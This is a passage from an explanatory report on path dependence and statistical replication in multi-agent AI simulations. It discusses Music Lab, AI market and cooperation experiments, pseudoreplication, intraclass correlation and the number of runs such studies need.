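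David answers that path dependence describes how a process unfolds, not whether its result is efficient. A path-dependent process may settle on an excellent outcome. He adds that people can remain in a bad arrangement because moving everyone at once is difficult, even if each would gladly move if the others did.

David's definition suits the interpretation of AI simulations because the aim is to find out whether a rerun would end differently, even if the difference is harmless. But the video recorder case is a warning against inferring path dependence from a good story about how an outcome came about. Page gives a similar warning about cars. Electric cars outsold gasoline cars at first, and all the competing engines benefited from increasing returns, but he thinks gasoline would win almost every rerun of history because fuel was much easier to get to a mostly rural population. This is only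 a judgment, because nobody can rerun the real car market the way researchers can rerun an artificial one.

### Eight parallel music markets

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts created a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website for teenagers. The site randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

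The researchers divided the social influence condition into eight separate worlds. Every world had the same songs and started with zero downloads, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, the social influence worlds listed them in a single column, most downloaded first, which made popularity much more noticeable.

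Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the songs' download shares, which is 0 if every song has the same share and approaches 1 if one song has all the downloads. In both experiments, downloads were distributed more unequally in all eight social influence worlds than in the independent one, and the inequality was greater in the second experiment than in the first.

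To measure unpredictability, the researchers calculated the difference in each song's download share between every pair of worlds, averaged these differences for each song, and then averaged across all songs. Some difference would arise even without social influence, because different people visited each world. To find out how much, they randomly split the independent participants into two groups and compared them, repeating this 1,000 times. The social influence worlds differed from one another more than these groups did, and the gap was wider in the second experiment.

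The design separates quality from luck, which a single real market cannot do. The independent condition measures how much a song appeals to this audience when nobody knows what others chose, and the parallel worlds show how much its success can vary when people do know. The songs and starting conditions were identical in every world and the software assigned people at random, so a song's lasting appeal cannot explain why it was a hit in one world and a failure in another. Salganik and colleagues found that better songs did better on average, and that the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

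"Quality" here means only popularity among these participants, and the researchers estimated it from a single independent world. The second experiment also changed two things at once, since a song at the top of a column gets more attention whether or not people care about its download count. Much of the increase from the first experiment to the second may therefore be due to position on the page. The distinction between position and download count hardly matters for an AI town, because agents can also act on whatever their prompts list first.

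*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers inverted the songs' popularity as shown to participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This is more direct evidence that an early error can cause a later outcome, because the researchers introduced the error themselves.

A comparable study of AI agents would need both parts of the Music Lab design. The experimenter would first run agents that cannot observe one another, to learn what the model tends to do alone, and then run several separate worlds in which agents can observe one another. If nearly all the isolated agents share food but some of the worlds become hostile, interaction must have produced the hostility.

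### How an AI town could preserve an accident

Features that could preserve an early accident are common in the designs of AI-agent societies, but how much these societies actually diverge has to be measured.

Memory can work much like a Pólya urn. In Smallville, retrieving a memory reset its recency score, which made that memory more likely to be retrieved again. Prompt space is limited, so each record that is included keeps another out. Page argues that such constraints, on space, time, money or attention, are a more basic cause of path dependence than increasing returns. Path dependence is stronger if the agents share a memory. If one agent falsely writes on the town's notice board that John stole grain, the report can enter twelve prompts at once and shape how everyone treats John.

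Imitation can settle an outcome within a few choices. Page describes an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Each drawn ball goes back until the same color has come up three times in a row, and then the other color is removed for good. This takes seven draws on average, and each color wins half the time. Agents would behave the same way if they copied any choice that three others in a row had made. An observer reading a log of the next 10,000 choices would see near-perfect agreement and could easily mistake it for a strong preference of the model.

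Retaliation can prolong the effects of a single mistake indefinitely. If two agents each copy what the other did the day before, and one takes food by accident, the other takes food the next day while the first shares. The day after that they swap roles, and the feud continues until something interrupts it. If the agents let a quarter of offenses pass, the feud ends after three retaliations on average. A small difference in how forgiving a model is may therefore determine whether an accident has lasting effects.

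Voting turns a temporary majority into a rule that appears in everyone's prompt. If twelve agents are each equally likely to vote yes or no, a proposal that needs seven votes passes 39% of the time. If repeal requires eight votes, each attempt succeeds only 19% of the time. The rule may also create support for itself by changing how agents behave, for example by giving some of them offices that they then vote to keep.

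Deaths are the clearest case because nothing reverses them. A dead agent cannot gather food, correct a rumor or change its vote. Deaths can also make other accidents permanent. If changing a rule always takes seven votes and only six agents are alive, the rules can never change.

Other features push runs of a town back toward the same outcome. When too many agents fish in the same lake, each catches less, so some have a reason to leave. Agents that can talk may also notice that a rule is harming them and agree to drop it together, much as Liebowitz and Margolis expect of people in markets. So a configuration can be path dependent in some respects but not others. Every run of a town might elect a leader, but if the choice depends entirely on who happened to speak first, then only electing a leader is a tendency of the model in that configuration, and who gets elected is luck.

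### When one long run could replace many

One long run can replace many short ones if the process is ergodic, which roughly means that the effects of its starting point and early history eventually disappear. Page gives four conditions that guarantee this: the number of possible states is finite, the current state determines the probabilities of what happens next, those probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other, directly or through other states. There is then only one long-run distribution, and the share of time that one long run spends in each state approaches the share of many separate runs that would be in that state late in the process.

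Suppose a town is always either calm or feuding. On each calm day there is a 10% chance that a feud starts, and on each feuding day a 30% chance that it ends. In the long run the town is calm 75% of the time. An experimenter could estimate that figure by watching one town for 10,000 days or by checking thousands of towns once each.

Even an ergodic process may take impractically long to reach its long-run distribution. If both chances are a hundred times smaller, the town is still calm 75% of the time in the long run, but a town that starts calm has a 97% chance of staying calm for a whole thirty-day simulation. Page notes that when there are very many states, the long-run distribution can take so long to appear that the prediction means nothing in practice.

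AI towns can violate the conditions in several ways. Once an agent has died, the town cannot return to any state in which that agent was alive. Memories accumulate, so the town may never be in the same state twice. Live news and changes to a hosted model alter the probabilities during the run. An experimenter may also want to know how often towns survive their first month, which a long-run average doesn't measure.

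Some narrower quantities may come close to meeting the conditions. If agents haggle over bread every morning and the effects of one day's bargaining fade by the next, a single long run could give a good estimate of the average price, though almost no evidence of how often towns starve. An experimenter can check by starting several long runs from different conditions and comparing their averages. If the averages differ by more than the fluctuations within each run can explain, one run was not enough. If they agree, one long run may be enough for that quantity in future, provided the configuration stays the same and the test's starting conditions were varied enough to expose any other lasting outcome.

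## What repeated runs of AI-agent societies show

When researchers run the same society of AI agents repeatedly, some outcomes can differ widely between runs while others come out the same every time. Whether the society looks repeatable therefore depends on which outcome the researchers measure.

### A market in which one company ended with 7% or 81%

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market for AI models. Six invented companies compete for customers over 40 rounds, each representing a month. A language model makes each company's decisions, dividing its budget between research, safety and product work. Language models also decide for the regulator and the funders, while customers and the press follow fixed rules. Customers choose partly by benchmark scores (results on standard tests), but their satisfaction depends on a company's true abilities,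 which the program keeps hidden.

In any round, a company may have an incident, such as a security breach. The chance starts at 20%, falls if the company spends more on safety, and rises with its market share. The program then draws the severity at random, and 7% of incidents are critical. In one run, the leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round because of a critical incident.

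Dave and colleagues followed one company, Orion Labs, through 50 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the decisions. Orion's final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, and the company finished as market leader in 37 of the runs. A single run would have had about a one-in-four chance of ending with a different leader.

The 50 runs used five versions of the benchmark rules, each with the same ten seeds. Runs that share a seed have the same early incidents, but later ones can differ because the companies' decisions affect the chance of an incident. The 50 runs therefore contain only ten sets of early incidents, each used five times. If the runs were independent, the standard error of Orion's 74% win rate would be about 6 percentage points. If the early incidents alone decided the winner, there would effectively be only ten observations, and the standard error would be about 14 points. The true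 figure is probably between the two.

The timing of Orion's first critical incident seems to matter:

| Orion's first critical incident | Runs | Highest share during the run | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 7 (all from one seed) | 5 | below 48% | 7–44% |
| Round 20 or later | 8 | 61–77% | 32–73% |
| None | 7 | not reported | 39–74% |

In those five runs, an early disaster struck before Orion had built up a large share, and the company never became dominant. Its final share still varied by up to 37 points among them, even though they had the same seed and the same early disaster. In the run where Orion reached 81%, its share was higher than any in the table, so it must have had a critical incident before round 20 in that run too, yet it did better than in any run without one. The benchmark rules, later incidents and the models' replies must account for some of the spread. The table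 covers only four seeds, and Dave and colleagues warn that its numbers are not estimates of frequency.

The same experiment also produced some very stable results. It mainly tested whether benchmarks become more trustworthy when evaluators keep the test questions secret. For each of 13 benchmarks, the researchers measured the gap between a company's score and the satisfaction of the customers who most needed the skills tested. They compared runs that had only secret benchmarks with runs that had only public ones and used the same seed. Secrecy widened the gap for three benchmarks (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning) and narrowed it for the other ten. For each benchmark, the gap changed in the same direction in all ten seeds.

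Dave and colleagues compared this with a version in which secrecy changed the timing and precision of scores, but not how much each skill counted toward them. In that version, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of seeds, roughly what chance would give. So the consistent directions came from the change in how the benchmarks weighted skills.

That also makes the stability less surprising, because the researchers chose the weights and kept them the same in every run. When they replaced the language models with simple rules and rescored the companies' final abilities, scoring alone accounted for at least 93% of the effect. The result also depends on the opening benchmarks. In the rule-based runs, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened if those benchmarks included a test of specialist knowledge.

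### Cooperation in three runs out of five

The market's rules include random incidents, but in an older experiment, runs diverged when almost the only source of chance was the text the models produced. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used models that are now long out of date, but it reports the result of each run separately.

The agents play a donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each, and in every round the program pairs them so that no two meet twice. One agent in each pair can give units to the other, which receives double the amount. The roles switch in the next round. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units. Before giving, an agent sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, so it can give more to agents that were generous.

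After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own versions, and the game starts again. A run lasts ten generations. A chance choice of words in the first generation can therefore persist in later strategies after the agent that wrote it is gone.

Vallinder and Hughes made five runs with each of three models. With GPT-4o, the agents' average resources declined over the generations in all five. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then crashed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation took hold in three runs and failed in two. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the three successful runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed ones.

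Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which a society ends in mutual defection. This is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence for it. Even if early generosity had no effect, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the three successful runs were also the three most generous at the start. A better test would fix the first generation's generosity at several levels and run many societies at each level.

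The measure of success, final resources, also exaggerates differences in behavior between runs, because resources compound. If every agent always gives 45%, the average agent ends a generation with about 259 units. At 50% it ends with about 394, and at 100% with 30,720.

In their discussion, Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "reliably generates cooperative communities". It did so in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so "reliably" isn't justified. The comparison of how strategies evolved has a related weakness, because it uses each model's best run and so shows only its luckiest result. Cost explains some of the small run counts, but not all. A run cost $10.21 with Claude and $0.09 with Gemini, so a hundred more Gemini runs would have cost $9.

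All five GPT-4o societies declined, while another model's societies had mixed outcomes in the same game. However, five runs could easily miss a success that happens one time in ten.

The split remained when Vallinder and Hughes let agents spend units to destroy twice as many of a recipient's. More Claude runs improved substantially, but the runs still varied a lot. Gemini's agents used the new option in 14% of encounters and ended up with fewer units, while Claude's used it in less than 0.1%.

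### A group preference that no single agent has

Even when agents are biased toward one outcome, chance can also lead a run to a different one. A naming game is a simple way to study this. The program repeatedly pairs agents at random, and each agent in a pair picks a name from the same list. Both score points if the names match. Each agent remembers only its own recent encounters, and nobody tells the agents which name the group should use.

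In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that whole populations of language-model agents could settle on one name in this way. They also found that populations could strongly favor a particular name even when individual agents showed no preference for it.

A small invented example shows how a group can favor one name even when its agents show no preference if asked alone. Suppose 24 agents each start with name A or name B, with equal probability. Whenever two agents with different names meet, one adopts the other's name, and in 55% of these meetings both leave with A. An experimenter who asks single agents to choose a name would find no bias, because the bias appears only in how agents respond to a disagreement.

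Each disagreement raises or lowers the number of agents using A by one. If *i* of the *N* agents start with A, the probability that A eventually takes over is

P(A wins) = (1 − *r*ⁱ) / (1 − *r*ᴺ), where *r* = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

Averaged over the random starting states, A wins in about 91% of runs with 24 agents. With 240 agents it almost always wins, because the small bias acts over many more meetings. A also recovers from most bad starts. Even if only eight of the 24 agents begin with A, it wins 81% of the time. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, nothing corrects for early luck.

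About 9% of the 24-agent runs still end with everyone using B, so a single run can mislead. Testing agents one at a time can also mislead, because it would suggest that each name should win half the time. Detecting the preference requires running the whole group repeatedly.

### Conversations that stay close in meaning

Some societies seem to have the opposite problem, with runs that are surprisingly alike. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to each other with no topic, task or assigned roles. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that they existed in an infinite space without rules. They tested five models, with three runs of 1,000 rounds for each.

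To compare meanings, they used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is 0 when their lists point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. Two other language models rated how similar pairs of excerpts were without being given the distances, and their ratings largely agreed with the distances.

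Kong and colleagues found that the agents kept using new words but the meaning of their conversations changed little, a pattern they call semantic collapse. The average distance between a run's first ten rounds and its last 500 was only 0.192. Human discussions on Reddit moved further from their openings than model-written discussions of the same topics and length. Separate runs of one model also stayed fairly close to each other.

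None of the 13 kinds of intervention tested reliably broadened the conversations. These included changing the prompts, removing the agents' memory, mixing models, adding agents, and inserting random disturbances every 30 rounds. Training a model to produce diverse text increased the distance between runs, but only because each run ended up repeating different nonsense.

Most interventions, however, had only three runs per model, so a moderate effect would be easy to miss. In a separate check, the standard error of the distance between runs averaged 0.066 with three runs per model and 0.033 with six. The evidence that the basic pattern recurs in every model tested and under many setups is stronger than the evidence that any particular intervention has no effect. Interaction between agents may not be necessary for the pattern, since a single model that kept reading its own output settled down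 in the same way.

Runs still differed at temperature 0. For two of the models, Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini, the average distances between runs were 0.45 and 0.27 at temperature 0 but only 0.02 and 0.04 at temperature 2. The low distances at temperature 2 reflect gibberish rather than agreement. The agents were producing fragments of words, code and several languages, and such text has much the same embedding from run to run.

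The differences between runs at temperature 0 have a simpler explanation than chaos. Each run gave the agents new names and identifiers, which appeared in their prompts, so the runs started from different states. Agents also spoke in a random order. Kong and colleagues think the names put the runs on different paths, which later replies preserved. Consistent with this, Phi-4's runs were on average three times as far from each other as from their own openings (0.45 against 0.15), which suggests that much of the difference was already there in the first ten rounds.

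Path dependence and convergence can therefore exist together. Kong and colleagues grouped the ten-round blocks of the long conversations into clusters by meaning. The run a block came from predicted its cluster better than whether it came early or late. Phi-4's agents, for example, might spend long stretches on clarifying tasks or on feedback and learning. But the centers of different clusters were on average only 0.162 apart. A run's history had a lasting effect on what its agents discussed, but within the narrow range of topics they were likely to discuss.

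These conversations involved no limited food supply, votes or deaths. In a simulation with these features, two towns could talk about cooperation in nearly the same words while only one starved, and the distance between their transcripts would barely reflect that difference.

### Does path dependence prevent replication?

One strong claim is that path dependence makes the large-scale trajectories of AI-agent simulations impossible to replicate stably. The evidence mostly supports this if "trajectory" means the sequence of events. Orion's rise and fall differed greatly between runs, and one successful Claude society was not enough to predict that the next would also succeed.

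Even rerunning a simulation with the same seed may not reproduce the same decisions. In a separate test, Dave and colleagues suddenly improved one company's model in round 25 and put a news report about it into every language model's prompt. In the first run, four of the five closed-source companies raised the share of their budgets that went to research, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The researchers then made three more runs, one of them with the original seed. In these, the changes ranged from a cut of 8 points to a rise of 4, and differed in direction from company to company. Yet in all four runs, the companies' written reasoning repeated the news report's phrases.

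Some large-scale features of a society depend less on chance than others. When Dave and colleagues removed incidents from the market, it became more concentrated around its leader in every run. The tendency toward one dominant company therefore seems to come from the market's rules and the companies' strategies, while incidents interrupt it. Which company dominates, and for how long, depends much more on chance.

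A model's writing style also stays recognizable from run to run. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on one set of runs to identify which of five models had written a text, then tested it on new runs. Over 1,000 rounds, the average probability it gave the correct model ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, depending on the model. Guessing would give 0.20, so the conversations had not erased the differences between models.

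How often an outcome occurs can be repeatable too, even when single runs are not. In the rule-based version of the AI market, secrecy widened the gap for clinical reasoning in 100% of seeds and for legal reasoning in 96%. A separate batch of 30 seeds gave 97% and 93%. If a process is path-dependent, a second batch of runs should show roughly the same range of outcomes in roughly the same proportions, although no run in it need match any run in the first. The rule-based market is an easy case, however, because it has no language models whose replies can vary.

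The outcomes that varied most across these experiments were who won, when a reversal happened, and whether a society close to a tipping point cooperated or failed. Outcomes repeated more often when something pushed every run in the same direction, such as a scoring rule or a model's habits of speech. This pattern comes from a handful of studies that measured very different things, so experimenters can't use it to predict which outcomes will repeat in a new simulated town. Still, some outcomes did repeat, so it is too broad to conclude that AI societies can't be replicated.

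### One agent working alone

A long task can be path dependent even when only one agent works on it. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave single agents 106 office tasks in real business software, such as accounting and project-management programs. Most tasks involved several programs and took more than 100 steps. The researchers restored the software to the same state before each attempt, so mistakes from one attempt did not carry over to the next.

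Within an attempt, though, the software keeps whatever the agent enters. If an agent files an invoice under the wrong customer at step 10, it may still be working from that record at step 150. Even rare errors can ruin a task this long. The top-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.7, took 175 steps on average. An agent with a 1% chance per step of making a mistake it never corrects would avoid such mistakes for all 175 steps only 17% of the time. Opus 4.7 fully completed 3.8% of the tasks, although it earned 43.9% of the available credit for partial progress.

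An agent's own early words can have a similar effect. Kong and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single model became less reliable when it received its instructions over several turns, partly because its early assumptions and attempted answers anchored its later replies. An agent working alone has to notice an early mistake itself, but in a society other agents may correct the mistake or spread it.

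## Why ten agents in one world are not ten observations

The ten agents in one run of an AI town depend on one another, just as the events in the run do. They may all have lived through the same famine, read the same notice board and voted under the same rules, so their actions are correlated. If a rumor in the first week makes all ten distrustful, an analyst who treats them as ten independent observations counts the effect of that rumor ten times. For a question about the model, the ten agents and everything they did may be a single observation.

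### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) gives the example of a researcher testing whether maple leaves decompose at different rates one meter and ten meters down in a lake. The researcher sinks eight bags of leaves at each depth but puts all eight at one spot. A month later, a statistical test finds a significant difference between the two sets of bags. This is good evidence that the two spots differ, but it does not establish an effect of depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

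Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as testing for the effect of a treatment (whatever the experimenter varies on purpose) when the treatment was not repeated or the repetitions were not independent. The unit of replication is whatever must be repeated independently. In Hurlbert's lake example, that unit is the location, and Hurlbert regards the bags as only measuring instruments. When researchers compare models in AI towns, the model is the treatment, the run is the unit of replication, and the agents correspond to the bags.

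Trained scientists often make this mistake. Hurlbert checked 176 ecological experiments published from 1960 on and found it in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. His *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993) names three common forms of pseudoreplication: simple, temporal and sacrificial. In an AI town, simple pseudoreplication would mean treating the ten agents of one run as ten repetitions, and temporal pseudoreplication would mean treating the thirty days of one run as thirty repetitions. Sacrificial pseudoreplication would mean running each model several times but pooling all the agents into one sample, which discards the information about how much the runs differ.

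Not everyone accepts the concept of pseudoreplication. Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry comes from misunderstanding hypothesis testing, randomization and statistical independence. Twenty years after his original paper, Hurlbert himself wrote that some experiments without repeated treatments still allow valid tests. The dispute matters less for AI towns than for lakes, because an experimenter can run the town again and measure, rather than assume, how much agents from one run resemble each other.

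### Separating the model from the run

A simple model splits an agent's outcome, such as its number of thefts, into three parts:

*y* = *M* + *R* + *A*

*M*, the model effect, is the average number of thefts over many runs of the configuration. *R*, the run effect, is how far this run lies above or below *M*, and every agent in the run shares it. *A*, the agent effect, is how far one agent lies above or below the others in its run.

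If an experimenter runs one town with each of two models, the difference between the towns' averages is

(*M*₁ − *M*₂) + (*R*₁ − *R*₂) + (average *A*₁ − average *A*₂)

With more agents, the last bracket shrinks toward zero. The middle bracket stays the same, because each run still has only one *R*. Suppose the agents average seven thefts in one town and four in the other. The gap of three could come entirely from the models or entirely from the runs. The second model's agents might even usually steal two more, with luck having moved the gap by five in the opposite direction. Every agent's record fits all three explanations equally well, because *M* and *R* affect the data only through their sum.

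Logging more days doesn't separate a model's tendencies (*M*) from the luck of the run (*R*), unless the effects of early accidents fade. A second run of each model helps, because *M* stays the same while *R* changes.

### What ten agents are worth

Let *B* be the variance of the run effects and *W* the variance of the agent effects within a run. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between runs:

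ρ = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

At ρ = 0, agents from the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs. At ρ = 1, all the agents in a run have the same outcome.

The average of *m* agents from one run has variance *B* + *W*/*m*. If each of the *m* agents came from a separate run, the variance would be (*B* + *W*)/*m*. Dividing one by the other gives the design effect, the factor by which sharing a run inflates the variance:

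design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing *m* by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative. For ten agents with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and 10 / 5.5 is about 1.8. Ten agents in one town therefore reveal the model's average about as precisely as 1.8 agents that each lived in a different town. Adding more agents barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ:

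| Agents in one run | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.00 | 1 |

In the invented town that collapses in 30% of runs, all twelve agents either survive or die together, so ρ is 1 for survival and the twelve agents count as one observation. The same agents might have a ρ near zero for another outcome, such as message length, so each outcome needs its own estimate of ρ. The correlation can also be negative. If every town elects exactly one mayor, one agent's success rules out the others', and the share of agents who become mayor is 1/12 in every run.

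Estimating ρ takes at least two runs, and preferably many more, because a single run gives no estimate of the variance between runs. Suppose the experimenter runs a ten-agent town repeatedly. Within a typical run, the number of thefts per agent has a variance of 4, and the average for each run has a variance of 4.4 across runs. Differences between agents alone would contribute 4/10 = 0.4 to the variance of the averages. That leaves 4 for *B*, the variance between runs, so ρ is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5.

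With these variances, an experimenter who can afford 100 agents per model should not put them all in one town. The standard error of the difference between two models would be about 2.8 thefts with one 100-agent town each, but 0.9 with ten ten-agent towns each. (This assumes that the larger town has the same variances, which is doubtful because its size makes it a different configuration.)

### How one model can differ significantly from itself

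A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work. The usual formulas assume independent observations, so applying them to individual actions in a shared world can produce tiny p-values that are meaningless for comparing models.

Suppose one model controls the agents in two towns with identical configurations. Each town's log contains 10,000 actions, including 300 thefts in the first town and 420 in the second. A standard test comparing the two theft rates, 3.0% and 4.2%, gives a p-value of about five in a million. If a different model had controlled each town, this would look like overwhelming evidence that one model was more dishonest.

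Suppose that the theft rate in this configuration varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A gap of 1.2 points or more then occurs in about 40% of pairs of runs. At the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, the test on individual actions finds a significant difference in about 72% of pairs, whereas a valid test would do so in 5%. Logging ten times as many actions per run raises the error rate to 91%, because the test can then detect smaller differences between runs, and two runs nearly always differ.

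The intraclass correlation in this example is only about 0.003, but it is multiplied by 9,999 in calculating the design effect, which comes to about 30. The 10,000 actions therefore provide about as much information as 335 independent ones. The five towns of *Emergence World* are likewise five runs, however many actions their logs contain.

### The unit depends on the claim

The claim determines what an experimenter has to repeat. In Hurlbert's example, bags at several spots along one depth support a claim about that depth in that lake, but a claim about a whole class of lakes requires bags in many lakes.

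Individual agents are sometimes the right unit of analysis. If ten agents each live alone in a separate copy of a world, they are ten observations of how the model behaves alone. Even within one run, an experimenter could warn six of twelve agents, chosen at random, about thieves and compare them with the other six. This would test the warning's effect in that run's history, but only if the warned agents didn't pass it on.

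Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, tested whether a single agent in the video game Minecraft gets better at a task after practicing a related one. Between practice and test, they reset the world and emptied the agent's inventory so that only its stored experience carried over. Every comparison used world seed 31, with the same layout for each type of task, and five agent seeds to vary the agent's randomness. Song and colleagues therefore limit their estimates to variation across agent seeds in these controlled worlds. More agent seeds would make the estimates more precise for those worlds, but testing whether practice helps on different terrain would require more worlds.

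Five repetitions were not many, even for the fixed worlds. In one task, agents had to collect acacia logs and make planks after practicing with birch. On average, they completed 5 percentage points more of the task than agents whose practice was unrelated or in the wrong order, with a 95% interval from −72 to +82 points. One seed had a gain of 100 points, and the others averaged a loss of 19 points.

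Richard and colleagues also recommend narrower claims about AI agents in military command. They conclude that documented testing practice doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrower ones, such as a measured run-to-run variance, are achievable if testing methods mature.

### Repeated attempts at the same world

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measured the similarity between repeated attempts by one model at the same world. It used 80 worlds, each a simulated scientific system such as two competing populations. An agent working alone buys experiments on the system and writes equations for it. It solves the world if its equations predict the results of hidden tests closely enough.

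Four models each made three attempts at each of their worlds. The last column of the table applies the design effect, with each world as a group and the attempts in place of the agents.

| Model | Worlds | Solved in each round of attempts | Intraclass correlation | Worth of three attempts at one world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 18, 18, 16 | 0.66 | 1.3 attempts at different worlds |
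| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 17, 16, 15 | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 20 | 11, 13, 13 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 9, 8, 12 | 0.55 | 1.4 |

The correlations for DeepSeek and Gemini are high partly because both models failed most worlds on every attempt. Repeating an attempt at such a world adds little information about how often the model would solve other worlds.

The repeats also suggest that when one model solves a world that another fails, much of the difference may be chance. Ji and colleagues had first run nine models once on each world and divided up the variance in the outcomes. The difficulty of the worlds and their subject areas accounted for 53%, and differences in how well models suited particular areas for 6%. The remaining 41% was specific to one model on one world, which could reflect either a model's aptitude for that world or chance. For DeepSeek and Gemini, the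 variance between repeated attempts was 63% as large as this remainder, and for GPT and Claude it was larger than the whole remainder. It can be larger because the remainder is an average over nine models, while GPT and Claude solved about half their worlds, and a yes-or-no outcome varies most when both answers are equally likely.

For a claim about worlds in general, testing new worlds is usually more useful than repeating the same ones. Ji and colleagues calculate that an estimate of a model's success rate from three attempts at each of 27 worlds would have 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance of an estimate from one attempt at each of 80 worlds. Uncertainty also grows with the scope of the claim. GPT solved 60% of the 80 worlds. The 95% interval is 52.5% to 67.5% for a claim about the benchmark's 20 subject areas, but 46.3% to 73.8% for a claim about subject areas of this kind in general. The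 second interval is wider because the broader claim is based on a sample of only 20 areas.

These correlations can't be applied to AI towns, because each agent in UNSATZ works alone. An agent's repeated attempts resemble one another because the task is the same. In a town, different agents may also behave alike because they talk to, copy and retaliate against one another.

### Clustered standard errors

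Researchers who test single models on lists of questions have a similar problem, because the questions often come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced them to clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Leaving out small corrections, the formula for *n* observations is

standard error = (1/*n*) √( Σ *D*² )

For each group, *D* is the sum of its observations' deviations from the overall average. The formula squares each group's *D* and adds up the squares. In an AI-town study, the groups would be runs. If some agents in a run steal more than average and others less, their deviations mostly cancel. If they all steal more, the deviations add up before they are squared, which makes the standard error larger.

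Miller compared clustered standard errors with ordinary ones on real results. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times as large (1.34 instead of 0.44). On MGSM, which asks each of 250 math problems in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Squaring the MGSM ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. Miller also warns against pooling several answers to one question as if they were answers to different questions.

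The formula doesn't work for a single run. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so with one run the standard error is zero, which looks like perfect certainty. With only a few runs, the standard error still tends to be too small. If every run has the same number of agents, an analyst can instead calculate one average per run and use the ordinary formula, with *n* as the number of runs. This gives nearly the same result and makes the number of observations obvious.

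*evalci* (2026) makes the method easier to apply by providing a Python library. According to the paper, the statistics already existed, but AI evaluations had no standard tool for them. It also notes that one model's results can differ between two tests by more than the published gap between two models. But software can't work out from a list of actions which agents lived in the same town, so the log has to record which run each action came from, and the analyst has to group the data by run.

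### Accidents that several runs share

Separate runs are not always independent either. Hurlbert describes rows of aquariums that share one heating or filtration system, where a single motor failure affects every tank on the system. In another example, a researcher puts the insecticide DDT in the tanks at one end of a bench but not in those at the other end. Someone leaves a bottle of formaldehyde open near the untreated tanks, and the researcher wrongly concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis in plankton.

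AI towns have the same problem if an experimenter makes all of one model's runs before its rival's, since the news or the server may change in between. When their accounts ran out of credit, Ji and colleagues had to move 34 of the 80 extra GPT and Claude attempts to another provider route. They kept the model and settings the same, but any difference between the routes would have looked like chance variation between attempts.

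Hurlbert's remedy is to intersperse the treatments. In an AI-town study, the experimenter would alternate the two models' runs, or start them in pairs on the same service. A server fault would then probably affect some runs of each model, and would mostly increase the spread within each model's runs rather than create a difference between the models.

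## How many runs are needed and how to report their spread

The number of runs needed depends on the question. Nine runs of each model may be enough to show that one model's towns cooperate more on average, but ruling out a disaster that occurs in 1% of towns takes about 300. Several of the studies described so far used five runs per configuration, which is far too few for most questions.

### Averages and differences between averages

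With few runs, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, so a 95% confidence interval has to extend further than the usual two standard errors: 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three. (These multipliers come from Student's *t*-distribution and assume that the outcomes roughly follow a bell curve.)

To compare the averages of two models, an experimenter can use an approximate formula:

*n* per model = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

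Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, which the formula takes to be the same for both models, and δ is the smallest difference that would matter. The formula follows from three facts:

1. The difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).
2. If the experimenter reports a difference only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, two identical models will appear to differ 5% of the time.
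3. If the true difference is δ, the observed one falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of it 20% of the time.
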